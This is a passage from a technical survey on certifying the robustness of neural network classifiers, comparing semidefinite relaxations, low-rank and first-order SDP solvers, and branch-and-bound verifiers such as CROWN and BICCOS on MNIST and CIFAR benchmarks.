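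The experiments are very small. Every percentage is a multiple of 20 and the plots show five flowers per network, so each percentage may be based on only five examples. The comparison between the coarse and fine divisions is also doubtful. The plain relaxation does not use the division, yet its solutions differ between the two settings, so the networks or the flowers probably differed.

On the 10-layer network, the method took between 143 and 166 seconds per flower, mostly on the linear program that finds the cuts. Lan and colleagues consider the method unlikely to scale, since every round solves the full semidefinite program again. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, compared with four for a flower.

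### One program for all rival classes

All these verifiers solve one program per rival class, which means 99 programs for an image from a set with 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues combine them. They introduce a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival class $j$, which is 1 if that class is the attacker's best target and 0 otherwise, and compute

$$\min\; f_y - \sum_{j \ne y} \beta_j f_j \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j\neq y} \beta_j = 1,\quad \beta_j^2 = \beta_j .$$

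The minimum is the smallest margin over all rivals, so a positive value certifies the image. The condition $\beta_j^2 = \beta_j$ is quadratic, so it fits the semidefinite format. The $\beta_j$ are added to the last block of the matrix, which then contains their products with the last hidden layer. After relaxation, the $\beta_j$ can take fractional values. Boyer and colleagues add constraints to limit the effect of this, such as one that pushes the selected class to score at least as high as the other rivals.

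They also delete the neurons that are always on. Each is a linear function of the previous layer, so the program can substitute that function for the neuron. The substitution creates products between non-adjacent layers, which no block contains, so the method replaces those products with linear upper and lower bounds. This makes the program smaller but the relaxation looser. On the narrower nine-layer network, the deletion more than halved the running time of the version by Lan and colleagues.

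On the wider nine-layer network, the combined program certified 15 more images than the older versions, but on the narrower one it certified 16 fewer. Unlike them, it merges the classes and deletes neurons, and it includes a much larger share of the product constraints (60% on the wider network and all of them on the narrower). The extra products, which merging the classes makes computationally feasible, probably explain the gain on the wider network. On the narrower network, even the full set of products did not offset the losses from the other two changes.

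With ten classes, merging does not save time compared with the simplest layered version. On the wider nine-layer network, the combined program took more than five times as long per image as the version by Batten and colleagues. With 100 classes, the combined program was faster. On a fully connected network for CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs, it averaged 35 minutes per image, while the older versions took 20 and 26 hours, each timed on a single image.

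The certificates on CIFAR-100 are weak in absolute terms. The network classified 139 of the 1,000 sampled images correctly, and the program certified 121 of those at a radius of 0.001, so the certified accuracy is 12.1%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that radius is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The experiment is good evidence that the running time no longer depends much on the number of classes, but it provides little evidence about robustness at radii where attacks are a concern.

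### Searching among low-rank matrices

Every positive semidefinite matrix can be written as $UU^\top$. Chiu and Zhang, in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, give $U$ only a few columns and optimise its entries directly. Because $UU^\top$ is positive semidefinite for any $U$, the solver no longer has to enforce that constraint, which otherwise takes the most computation. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, the full matrix has about 485,000 distinct entries, while a $U$ with 10 columns has 9,850. Zhang had used a two-column version in 2020 to study when the relaxation is exact.

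Each row of $U$ is the vector that represents one neuron, and the number of columns, $r$, is the dimension of these vectors. The problem is the original attack problem when $r = 1$, where all the vectors lie on one line, and the full relaxation when $U$ has as many columns as rows. The minimum never increases as $r$ grows, so every $r$ gives a valid lower bound on the margin, provided the solver finds the global minimum.

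The problem in terms of $U$ is not convex, so a solver may not find the global minimum. Chiu and Zhang start a general-purpose solver from the activations of the worst image that PGD found and accept a local minimum. A local minimum does not give a lower bound on the margin, so the bound must be proved separately.

### How a local solution yields a proof

Along with its solution, the solver returns a multiplier for each constraint. These can prove a bound by themselves. In the two-unit network, suppose that a solver claims an upper bound of 2.41 on $z_1 + z_2$ and returns the multipliers 0.7 for the two ReLU equations, 0.85 for the limit on $x_1$ and 0.35 for the limit on $x_2$. From these we form

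$$\begin{aligned} q = 2.41 - (z_1 + z_2) &+ 0.7\,\big[z_1(z_1 - x_1 - x_2) + z_2(z_2 - x_1 + x_2)\big] \\ &- 0.85\,(1 - x_1^2) - 0.35\,(1 - x_2^2). \end{aligned}$$

In any real run, the expression in square brackets is zero, and $1 - x_1^2$ and $1 - x_2^2$ are nonnegative, so $z_1 + z_2 \le 2.41 - q$. If $q$ could never be negative, this would prove the claim.

The expression $q$ is a quadratic form in $v = (1, x_1, x_2, z_1, z_2)$, so it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix times the squared length of $v$. That eigenvalue is about −0.00087, and because it is negative, it does not quite prove the bound of 2.41. The squared length is at most 7 (1 for the constant, 1 for each input and 4 for the two outputs together), so $q$ is at least −0.0061, which proves that $z_1 + z_2$ is at most 2.4161. This bound is within 0.002 of the relaxation's exact optimum, even though the multipliers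 were rounded to two decimals.

Chiu and Zhang use the same argument with the sign reversed. If $\gamma$ is the claimed lower bound on the margin, $S$ the matrix built from the multipliers and $R^2$ an upper limit on the squared length of $v$, then

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \gamma + R^2 \min\{0,\; \lambda_{\min}(S)\} .$$

The inequality holds for any multipliers with the right signs, so a poor local minimum gives a weak but still valid bound.

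If the smallest eigenvalue is clearly negative, its eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution. The algorithm adds a column to $U$, takes a small step in that direction and restarts the solver. In the reported experiments, 10 columns were enough to reduce the gap between the solution and the proven bound to about $10^{-8}$. A theoretical guarantee requires a number of columns on the order of the square root of the number of neurons, and counterexamples exist just below that threshold.

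The problems for all values of $r$ share the same multiplier problem, whose best value is the optimum of the full relaxation. The low-rank method therefore cannot prove a tighter bound than the full SDP with the same constraints, but it needs much less computation to reach the same bound.

### The condition on preactivations

The theory requires the solver's multipliers to exist and be unique. Chiu and Zhang prove this for solutions in which no neuron's input, or preactivation, is exactly zero. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $z$, the gradient of $z(z - x)$ vanishes at $x = z = 0$, so no multiplier on the constraint $z(z - x) = 0$ can balance the other gradient terms there, and the solver may not find valid multipliers. Chiu and Zhang consider the condition mild and compare it with the usual assumption that lets gradient descent train ReLU networks.

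The second part of the condition is that the vector for each neuron's input must have a component off the line that represents ordinary numbers. If the vector lies exactly on that line and the neuron is on, the inequality $z \ge x$ and the equation $z(z-x) = 0$ have parallel gradients, so the multipliers are not unique. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where the relaxation is exact. If either part of the condition fails, the certificate is still valid but may not be tight.

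### Results on an adversarially trained network

The main experiment reused three small MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues, with ordinary, adversarial and LP-based training. Chiu and Zhang ran the verifiers on a laptop and counted how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified images each one certified. They compared their method with the best possible LP and with α,β-CROWN, a competition-winning verifier that splits unstable neurons into on and off cases, which they ran with a 300-second limit. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image.

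| Training | Ball | Not broken by PGD | Low-rank SDP with layer bounds | Low-rank SDP without | α,β-CROWN | Best possible LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial | $\ell_2$, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 760 (124 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 (16 s) |
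| Adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 366 (125 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 (15 s) |
| Ordinary | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 732 | 696 (127 s) | 534 (27 s) | 424 (159 s) | 232 (16 s) |
| Ordinary | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 401 | 267 (229 s) | 127 (154 s) | 238 (43 s) | 10 (5 s) |

On the adversarially trained network at $\ell_2$ radius 1.0, the method certified 76.2% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.9% for the LP and 67.2% for α,β-CROWN. PGD failed to break 77.4%, so only 12 images in 1,000 were neither certified nor broken. The network misclassifies about 3% of the test set, so the method's certified accuracy over all test images would be nearer 74%.

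Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the kind the network was trained against, the low-rank method loses its advantage. At radius 0.10, α,β-CROWN certified as many images in 2 seconds as the low-rank method did in 87, and at 0.15 it certified 51 more. For adversarially trained networks, the results therefore favor the low-rank method only under $\ell_2$ perturbations. On the network with ordinary training, the low-rank method certified more images than α,β-CROWN in both norms, though it took about five times as long at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.05.

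The $\ell_\infty$ results can also be compared with those of the full relaxation, which Dathathri and colleagues had applied to the same adversarially trained network at radius 0.1. They certified 94% of the images that PGD failed to break, and the low-rank method certified 95% on a different sample. The restriction to a few columns evidently weakened certification little, if at all.

Chiu and Zhang also trained networks with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers of 100 neurons and averaged the bounds over ten images and nine rival classes per image. Without layer bounds, the low-rank relaxation became loose at six layers and was worse than the LP at nine. Adding layer bounds kept it clearly tighter than the LP at every depth. This is evidence against Ueda and colleagues' suggestion that layer bounds add little, at least for networks wider than theirs.

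## Solving the relaxation for convolutional networks

All the networks in the low-rank experiments have fewer than 1,000 hidden neurons. Convolutional networks have many more, because each filter produces an output at many positions in the image. Sixteen filters that move across an MNIST digit in steps of two pixels produce about 3,000 neurons in the first layer alone.

### Why interior-point solvers stop at small networks

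MOSEK, the solver used for the 2018 results, uses an interior-point method, which solves a system of linear equations at every step to update all the unknowns at once. With $n$ neurons, the matrix has about $n^2/2$ distinct entries. A system that links every entry to every other needs memory of order $n^4$, and solving it takes time of order $n^6$. Dathathri and colleagues give these estimates and put the memory for 10,000 activations at about 10 petabytes. With that many activations, the matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, so the system has about $1.25 \times 10^{15}$ distinct coefficients, each taking 8 bytes.

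This is a worst case for semidefinite programs in general. The relaxation has only a few constraints per neuron, so a solver can work with a much smaller system. Boyer and colleagues ran MOSEK on a matrix with 2,585 rows, for their wider nine-layer network, on a machine with 264 gigabytes of memory. By the formula above, that run would have needed about 45 terabytes.

Running time is the more serious limit in practice. The average time per image rose from under 2 hours on their narrower network, whose matrix has 1,685 rows, to 13.6 hours on the wider one. This is roughly in proportion to the 4.6th power of the number of rows. Two measurements are too few to extrapolate reliably, but at that rate a single image on a network with 10,000 activations would take the same 64-core machine about nine months.

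### A valid bound from any multipliers

Dathathri and colleagues avoid the large matrix of unknowns by solving the dual problem, which has at most five unknowns per activation. For 10,000 activations, the dual has at most about 50,000 unknowns instead of 50 million.

Let $\varphi(x)$ be a rival class's lead over the true class, where $x$ now stands for all $N$ activations of the network, including the pixels. An upper bound below zero proves that the rival cannot win. The method first uses the layer bounds to rescale every activation to the range from −1 to 1. It then writes each constraint of the quadratic program as $h_j(x) \le 0$ and combines them with the objective into a Lagrangian:

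$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda) = \varphi(x) - \sum_j \lambda_j h_j(x), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0 .$$

Each neuron contributes up to four constraints: the two linear ReLU inequalities, the product condition $z(z - w\cdot x) \le 0$, and the upper bound on $z^2$. As in the proofs for low-rank solutions, any upper bound on $\mathcal{L}$ also bounds the rival class's margin over the correct class, because every $h_j \le 0$ in an actual forward pass.

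Since all the constraints are linear or quadratic, the Lagrangian is a quadratic function,

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda) = c(\lambda) + g(\lambda)^\top x + \tfrac12 x^\top H(\lambda)\, x = c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 v^\top M(\lambda)\, v,$$

$$v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M(\lambda) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & g(\lambda)^\top\\ g(\lambda) & H(\lambda)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Maximising a quadratic function over a box is hard in general, so the method bounds it with one more set of multipliers, $\kappa_0, \dots, \kappa_N \ge 0$. If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda)$ has no negative eigenvalue, then

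$$v^\top M(\lambda)\,v \;\le\; \sum_i \kappa_i v_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \kappa_i ,$$

where the second step holds because no entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. So $\varphi(x)$ is at most $c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i$.

If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, say $-\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every $\kappa_i$ raises it to zero. With $\delta = 0$ when no correction is necessary, the quantity to minimise is

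$$f(\lambda,\kappa) = c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{N}(\kappa_i + \delta).$$

The only constraints left are that $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ cannot be negative, which a solver can enforce by setting negative values to zero. Every non-negative choice gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop as soon as $f$ falls below zero, even if it hasn't reached the optimum. With the same quadratic constraints, the lowest possible value of $f$ equals the optimum of the 2018 relaxation, so the reformulation itself doesn't loosen the bound.

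The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows how this works. The true maximum of $z_1 + z_2$ is 2, and the relaxation's optimum is 2.414. Suppose that both product conditions get the same multiplier $\mu$, all other entries of $\lambda$ are zero, and $\kappa$ takes its best value for each $\mu$:

| $\mu$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on $z_1 + z_2$ | 4 | 3.08 | 2.50 | 2.414 | 2.50 |

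At $\mu = 0$ the bound equals the one from interval arithmetic. A solver that stops at $\mu = 0.25$ or overshoots to $\mu = 1$ gets a looser but still valid bound.

The correction by $\delta$ matters when $\kappa$ is too small. For $\mu = 0.5$, the constant $c$ is 1 and the best $\kappa$ is $(1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, in the order constant, $x_1$, $x_2$, $z_1$, $z_2$. If the solver has only reached 1 for the $x_1$ entry, the formula without the correction gives a bound of 2.25, which these multipliers do not prove. The smallest eigenvalue is then −0.225, and adding 0.225 to all five entries of $\kappa$ raises the bound to 2.81. In a network with 10,000 activations, the correction applies to 10,001 entries, so a smallest eigenvalue of −0.0001 raises the bound by 0.5. Accurate eigenvalues therefore matter more in larger networks.

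### How the solver runs

The solver starts with layer bounds from CROWN, sets $\lambda$ to zero and computes the best $\kappa$ for that $\lambda$ from a formula. It then repeatedly finds the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda)$, computes how $f$ changes with each multiplier while holding that eigenvector fixed, and moves the multipliers slightly in the direction that lowers $f$. This is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only slopes, and Dathathri and colleagues named it SDP-FO.

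The Lanczos algorithm finds the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. It starts from some vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, and looks for the combination of the resulting vectors that comes closest to that eigenvector. The algorithm needs only the product of the matrix with a given vector, not the matrix itself.

For a neural network, the Lagrangian consists of the network's linear maps and entry-by-entry multiplications. $M(\lambda)$ contains the Lagrangian's first and second derivatives, so multiplying it by a vector amounts to differentiating the Lagrangian in the direction of that vector. Standard machine-learning software does this automatically, using about twice the computation of one forward and one backward pass through the network. In a convolutional layer, the software slides the filters across the image without building the layer's full weight matrix. Memory use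 grows in proportion to the number of activations times the number of vectors that Lanczos keeps.

The Lanczos estimate cannot lie below the true smallest eigenvalue, so any error makes the bound look better than it is, which would make a certificate unsound. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed the final bound with a full eigendecomposition, which took about 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with about 0.1 seconds for 200 Lanczos iterations. On one network, the exact value was worse than the Lanczos estimate by 0.14 on average. Even one full decomposition may be impractical for still larger networks. For these, they suggest using proven limits on the Lanczos error, which would hold with high probability rather than certainty.

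Each step is fast, but the team allowed up to 60,000 of them for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 on CIFAR-10. Checking one image against one rival class took up to about 3 hours on one GPU, though most proofs finished sooner. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which describes a competing verifier, puts the total for 200 images at 5,400 GPU-hours, or the full 3 hours for each of nine rival classes per image.

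### What it proved

The experiments used two architectures, each with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected hidden layer. CNN-A has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has about 2 million weights and 20,000 activations. In a network's name, "Adv" means it was trained only on attacked images, and "Mix" means it was trained on attacked and unaltered images with equal weight. A final "4" means the training attacks had about twice the radius used for certification. The percentages in the table are out of 500 test images.

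| Network | $\epsilon$ | Correct when unaltered | Not broken by PGD | Proved by SDP | Proved by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

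On the MNIST network, the SDP bound puts the robust error between 4.8% and 12.2%. This is close to the method's result on the best fully connected network, although the MNIST network has about ten times as many activations. The SDP bound is non-vacuous on all five networks, while the LP bound is vacuous on three.

The results weaken at larger radii. On an MNIST network trained and tested at $\epsilon = 0.3$, 80.0% of the images withstood PGD, but the SDP certified only 43.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 30.6% of the images withstood PGD on a CNN-A-Adv network and the SDP certified 18.0%. On a CNN-A-Mix network, 26.4% withstood PGD and the SDP certified 9.0%. The 9.0% bound is vacuous by the 90% convention.

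The SDP's advantage over the LP also depends on training. On CNN-A-Adv-4, the SDP certified 40.0% of the images as robust at 2/255, and the LP certified 38.9%. Training at the larger radius evidently left little slack in the LP for the SDP to remove. For a network like this, the SDP takes hours longer and certifies only slightly more images.

### The gap on the larger network

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between PGD and the SDP is much larger for CNN-B than for CNN-A on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The difference is clearest when comparing networks trained the same way.

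| Training radius | Network | Not broken by PGD | Proved by SDP | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2/255 | CNN-A-Adv | 53.8% | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.2/255 | CNN-B-Adv | 64.0% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| 4.4/255 | CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.4% | 40.0% | 9.4% |
| 4.4/255 | CNN-B-Adv-4 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 16.0% |

With training at the smaller radius, CNN-B withstands PGD on about ten percentage points more images than CNN-A but is certified on about seven points fewer. The exact differences are uncertain because, according to the paper, the SDP figures for the two CNN-A networks here come from only 100 images, although 100 images could not give the reported 39.6%. The SDP and LP results for CNN-A-Adv are also identical to those for CNN-A-Mix, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Still, the share of images that are neither broken by PGD nor certified grows so much in the first pair that sampling error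 is unlikely to explain it.

CNN-B's greater width may explain the difference. Each neuron in its second layer combines 512 inputs, compared with 256 in CNN-A, and more inputs per neuron tend to widen the layer bounds, which would loosen the relaxation. Depth cannot explain the difference, since both architectures have three hidden layers.

In preliminary experiments, the gap grew further with network size. The authors conclude that larger networks need improvements in "either the formulation or optimization process", but do not say which is the main obstacle.

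### Loose relaxation or unfinished optimisation

For convolutional networks, a weak attack or a loose relaxation can leave an image undecided, and so can a solver that stops before it gets near the relaxation's optimum.

Weak attacks explain only a minority of the undecided images on CNN-B-Adv. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a later branch-and-bound verifier that proved 54.5% of a 200-image sample robust. The samples differ, but this result suggests that roughly 20 of the 31 undecided percentage points were robust images that the SDP solver failed to certify.

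It is harder to tell how much of the gap on those images comes from the relaxation and how much from the solver. On the small fully connected MLP-Adv, the comparison with MOSEK showed that the relaxation caused most of the gap. The same comparison is infeasible on CNN-A and CNN-B because an interior-point solver would need too much memory.

The only related measurement on a convolutional network is the difference of 0.14 between the Lanczos and exact bounds on CNN-A-Mix. The gap between the certified bound and the PGD result averaged 0.60 on this network, so the eigenvalue error is not negligible. But the difference does not measure how far the multipliers are from their best values, because a solver could compute the eigenvalues exactly and still be far from the optimum.

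The solver may be the problem on the larger network, CNN-B, which has about twice as many multipliers as CNN-A but had the same limit of 150,000 steps. The same eigenvalue error also raises the bound twice as much on CNN-B, because the correction applies to twice as many entries. The optimisation was delicate even on small networks. On one of them, the slopes for the product multipliers were around 1,000 while their final values were around 0.01, and the team had to cut the step size for these multipliers by a factor of ten.

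The gap may equally come from the relaxation, since it depends on layer bounds from CROWN, a much looser method. Computing the layer bounds with the SDP itself would require two more runs for every hidden neuron. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra computation as a reason why semidefinite verifiers do not compute their own layer bounds. Running the solver on CNN-B for much longer, with the layer bounds held fixed, would show how much of the gap comes from stopping early.

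### A decoder instead of a classifier

The same solver can verify properties other than classification. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Dathathri and colleagues tested whether small changes to the code could push the squared reconstruction error above 40.97 for a convolutional MNIST decoder with about 10,000 activations. That threshold is the median squared distance between a digit and the nearest digit with a different label. The error is quadratic in the decoder's output, so it fits directly into the semidefinite format but not into a linear program.

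The method certified half of the test images for changes of up to about 0.5 standard deviations of the code, while interval arithmetic certified half only for changes of up to about 0.01. This 50-fold difference somewhat overstates the SDP's advantage, since interval arithmetic is the loosest of the common bounds. But for changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations, the share of images certified closely matches the share that PGD failed to break, so the bound is tight in that range. Each case took up to 7 hours, and a full eigendecomposition took about 2 hours.

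### Larger networks since 2020

CNN-B still appears to be the largest network on which anyone has run the full relaxation. The low-rank solver from *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* has not solved it for a larger one. *SDP-CROWN* tested this solver on nine networks, including the CNN-A and CNN-B architectures with newly trained weights, and it finished on only one, a small fully connected network. It certified 53% of the images on that network under $\ell_2$ perturbations, where PGD attacks put the upper limit at 54%, and took about 0.3 hours per image. On two of the convolutional networks, the linear programs that supply its layer bounds did finish, so the semidefinite step itself must have been too slow.

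Chiu and colleagues still say that semidefinite relaxations take too much computation above 10,000 neurons, even with special solvers and hardware. The 2020 solver ran on about 20,000 activations, so the 10,000-neuron figure is better read as a judgement about acceptable running times than as a hard limit. Boyer and colleagues, also writing in 2026, still use MOSEK on fully connected networks, and MOSEK failed on the undivided relaxation of their CIFAR-100 network. They expect new semidefinite solvers that run on GPUs to help, but have not yet tested one on this problem.

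## Branch-and-bound verifiers and bounds borrowed from semidefinite programming

A semidefinite verifier computes one bound for each rival class, and each bound is slow to compute. Branch-and-bound verifiers use a linear bound that is faster to compute, and repeat it on smaller and smaller pieces of the problem until they have proved every piece or run out of time.

### Splitting a neuron into two cases

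The LP relaxation is loose only at unstable neurons, where it replaces the ReLU with a triangle. We can split such a neuron into two cases. It is either on, and its output equals its input, or off, and its output is zero. Both cases are linear, so neither needs the triangle. Each case also adds a constraint on the image, since the neuron's input must be at least zero if it is on and at most zero if it is off. Together the cases cover the whole perturbation ball, so the larger of their upper bounds is valid for the original problem.

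In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, $z_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2. Suppose a verifier must prove that the sum stays below 2.5.

| Case | What remains to maximise | LP bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | $z_1 + z_2$, both with triangles | 3 |
| $z_1$ off | $z_2$, with a triangle | 2 |
| $z_1$ on | $x_1 + x_2 + z_2$, with a triangle for $z_2$ | 3 |
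| $z_1$ on, $z_2$ off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| $z_1$ on, $z_2$ on | $2x_1$ | 2 |

The case with $z_1$ off is finished after one split, because its bound is below 2.5. The bound for the case with $z_1$ on is no better than the bound for the original problem, so the verifier splits that case again on $z_2$, and both halves then have a bound of 2. The proof requires solving five linear programs.

The semidefinite relaxation proves the same claim with a single program, since its bound is 2.41. But if the claim were that the sum stays below 2.2, the semidefinite program would fail however long it ran, while the same five linear programs would still succeed. Branching is complete because no relaxation is left once every unstable neuron is split. The drawback is that the number of cases can double with each split, so 40 unstable neurons could produce about a trillion cases.

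### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable neuron gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $w\cdot x$ ranges from $s$ to $t$, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

$$z \ge 0,\qquad z \ge w\cdot x,\qquad z \le t\,a,\qquad z \le w\cdot x - s\,(1-a).$$

The inequalities force $z = w \cdot x$ when $a = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $a = 0$. If $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1, they reduce to the LP triangle. The solver starts from that relaxation and fixes the $a$ variables one at a time.

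Stable neurons need no such variable, so tight layer bounds make the search smaller from the start. Earlier exact methods could take hours on a single image for a network with about 100 hidden units. Raghunathan and colleagues credit Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake with greatly improving on this in 2018 through careful preprocessing and pruning of the search.

On the gradient-trained network of 2018, Tjeng and Tedrake's exact solver gave a certified error of 30%, compared with 20% for the SDP. An exact solver run to completion would certify every robust image, so it could not do worse than a relaxation on the same images. The extra ten points must therefore come mostly from images on which the solver stopped early. Branching is hard on this network because about 375 of its units are unstable for a typical input, and the solver has to fix a variable for each.

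The same solver did much better on convolutional networks. It reached a certified error of 7.2% on an adversarially trained one and 4.4% on one trained with an LP bound. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed these lower errors to the convolutional architecture, but they had no SDP result on either network for comparison. Still, the 7.2% result shows that the SDP was not the only method in 2018 that gave a useful guarantee for an adversarially trained MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

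### From CROWN to cutting planes

A general-purpose solver handles each case as a separate linear program, which is slow when there are thousands of cases. The CROWN family of verifiers replaces the linear program with a calculation that resembles a backward pass through the network, and a GPU can run it on many cases at once.

CROWN starts from the output, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and the procedure repeats until only the input is left. The final linear function $g^\top x + h$ has a closed-form minimum over the perturbation ball, which for an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $\bar x$ is $g^\top\bar x + h - \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$.

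The line above an unstable ReLU is the upper side of the triangle. The line below can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and the choice matters. To bound $z_1 - z_2$ from above in the two-unit network, we need a line above $z_1$ and one below $z_2$:

$$z_1 - z_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2) - \alpha(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the bound is 3, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is 2, which is exact. CROWN chooses the slopes with a heuristic, while α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent. Both relax each neuron separately, so without branching they are limited by the convex relaxation barrier.

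β-CROWN adds the branching. Each split brings a constraint such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ for the case in which $z_1$ is off, and a formula for the extreme value over the whole ball would ignore it. β-CROWN puts the constraint into the linear function with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Suppose that we want an upper bound on $z_2 + x_2$ in this case. The triangle gives $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + 1$, which is 2 at the corner where both inputs are 1, although that corner violates the constraint. Subtracting $\beta(x_1+x_2)$ can only raise the expression where the constraint holds, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With $\beta = \tfrac12$ the inputs cancel and the bound drops to 1, the true maximum.

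GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also use cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but the relaxed solution violates. The inequalities $z_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $z_2 \le 1 - x_2$, which earlier gave the exact answer for the two-unit network without any split, are cutting planes. Both verifiers take cuts from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS also derives them from finished branches. For example, if it has already ruled out a counterexample with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, then $a_3 \le a_7$ holds in every case left to check.

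### Where branching has overtaken the SDP

In 2020, the first-order SDP solver clearly outperformed mixed-integer programming under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on the adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. But in the later low-rank SDP experiments on the same network, α,β-CROWN (the combined branching verifier) matched the SDP at $\epsilon = 0.1$ in a fraction of the time and certified more images at $\epsilon = 0.15$.

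The difference is larger on CNN-B-Adv, the convolutional CIFAR-10 network on which the first-order SDP solver left many images undecided. BICCOS, a branching verifier, later certified 54.5% of images on this network, against 32.8% for the SDP solver. The samples differ, but a gap of more than 20 points is far outside the sampling error.

In these comparisons, branch-and-bound now certifies at least as many images as the SDP on adversarially trained networks under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and it is much faster on the small network. In this norm, the SDP keeps an advantage only on the small network with ordinary training, where the low-rank method certified somewhat more images than α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN was limited to 300 seconds per image, so it might match the low-rank method if given more time.

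Results from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, support the same conclusion. α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022 using linear bounds, branching and cuts, without solving a semidefinite program. *SDP-CROWN* notes that many highly ranked tools in later years also rely on bound propagation, the general name for CROWN-style calculations. The competition's time limits favour such tools.

### Why linear bounds fit a Euclidean ball badly

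CROWN needs a lower and an upper limit for each neuron to compute its lines, and these limits describe a box. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, however, the allowed inputs form a ball. The smallest box around an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre. For an MNIST image, $\sqrt{784} = 28$, so the lines must hold at points up to 28 times as far from the centre as the attacker can reach.

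In its last step, CROWN minimises its linear function over the ball itself, which again takes only a formula. But CROWN chose the lines to be valid on the whole box, and this loosens the bound, in the worst case by the same factor of $\sqrt n$.

In the experiments of *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* on the adversarially trained two-layer network, CROWN on its own certified only 45 of 1,000 images at $\ell_2$ radius 1.0, while α,β-CROWN certified 672 and the low-rank SDP certified 762. Branching recovers most of what CROWN loses on this network, but it falls further behind the low-rank SDP as the radius grows, because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable and more splits are then needed within the same 300 seconds. At radius 1.3, the low-rank SDP certified 569 of the 614 images that PGD failed to break, and α,β-CROWN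 certified 399. On the network with ordinary training at radius 0.7, the low-rank SDP certified 381 of 485 such images, and α,β-CROWN certified 124. The low-rank SDP certified more images than α,β-CROWN in all nine $\ell_2$ settings that Chiu and Zhang tried, which covered three ways of training.

The box around the input accounts for only part of the looseness in the bounds. The best possible LP uses the exact ball as its input set but still relaxes each hidden neuron separately. It certified only 209 images at radius 1.0.

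### A linear bound from a small semidefinite program

SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass and changes only the constant term of each linear bound. For a layer whose inputs $x$ lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat x$, and for output weights $c$, CROWN supplies a slope $g$ and a constant $h$ such that

$$c^\top \max(0,x) \;\ge\; g^\top x + h$$

everywhere in the box around the ball. The same slope usually allows a higher constant if the inequality only has to hold in the ball. The best constant is the minimum of $c^\top\max(0,x) - g^\top x$ over the ball, which is a non-convex problem.

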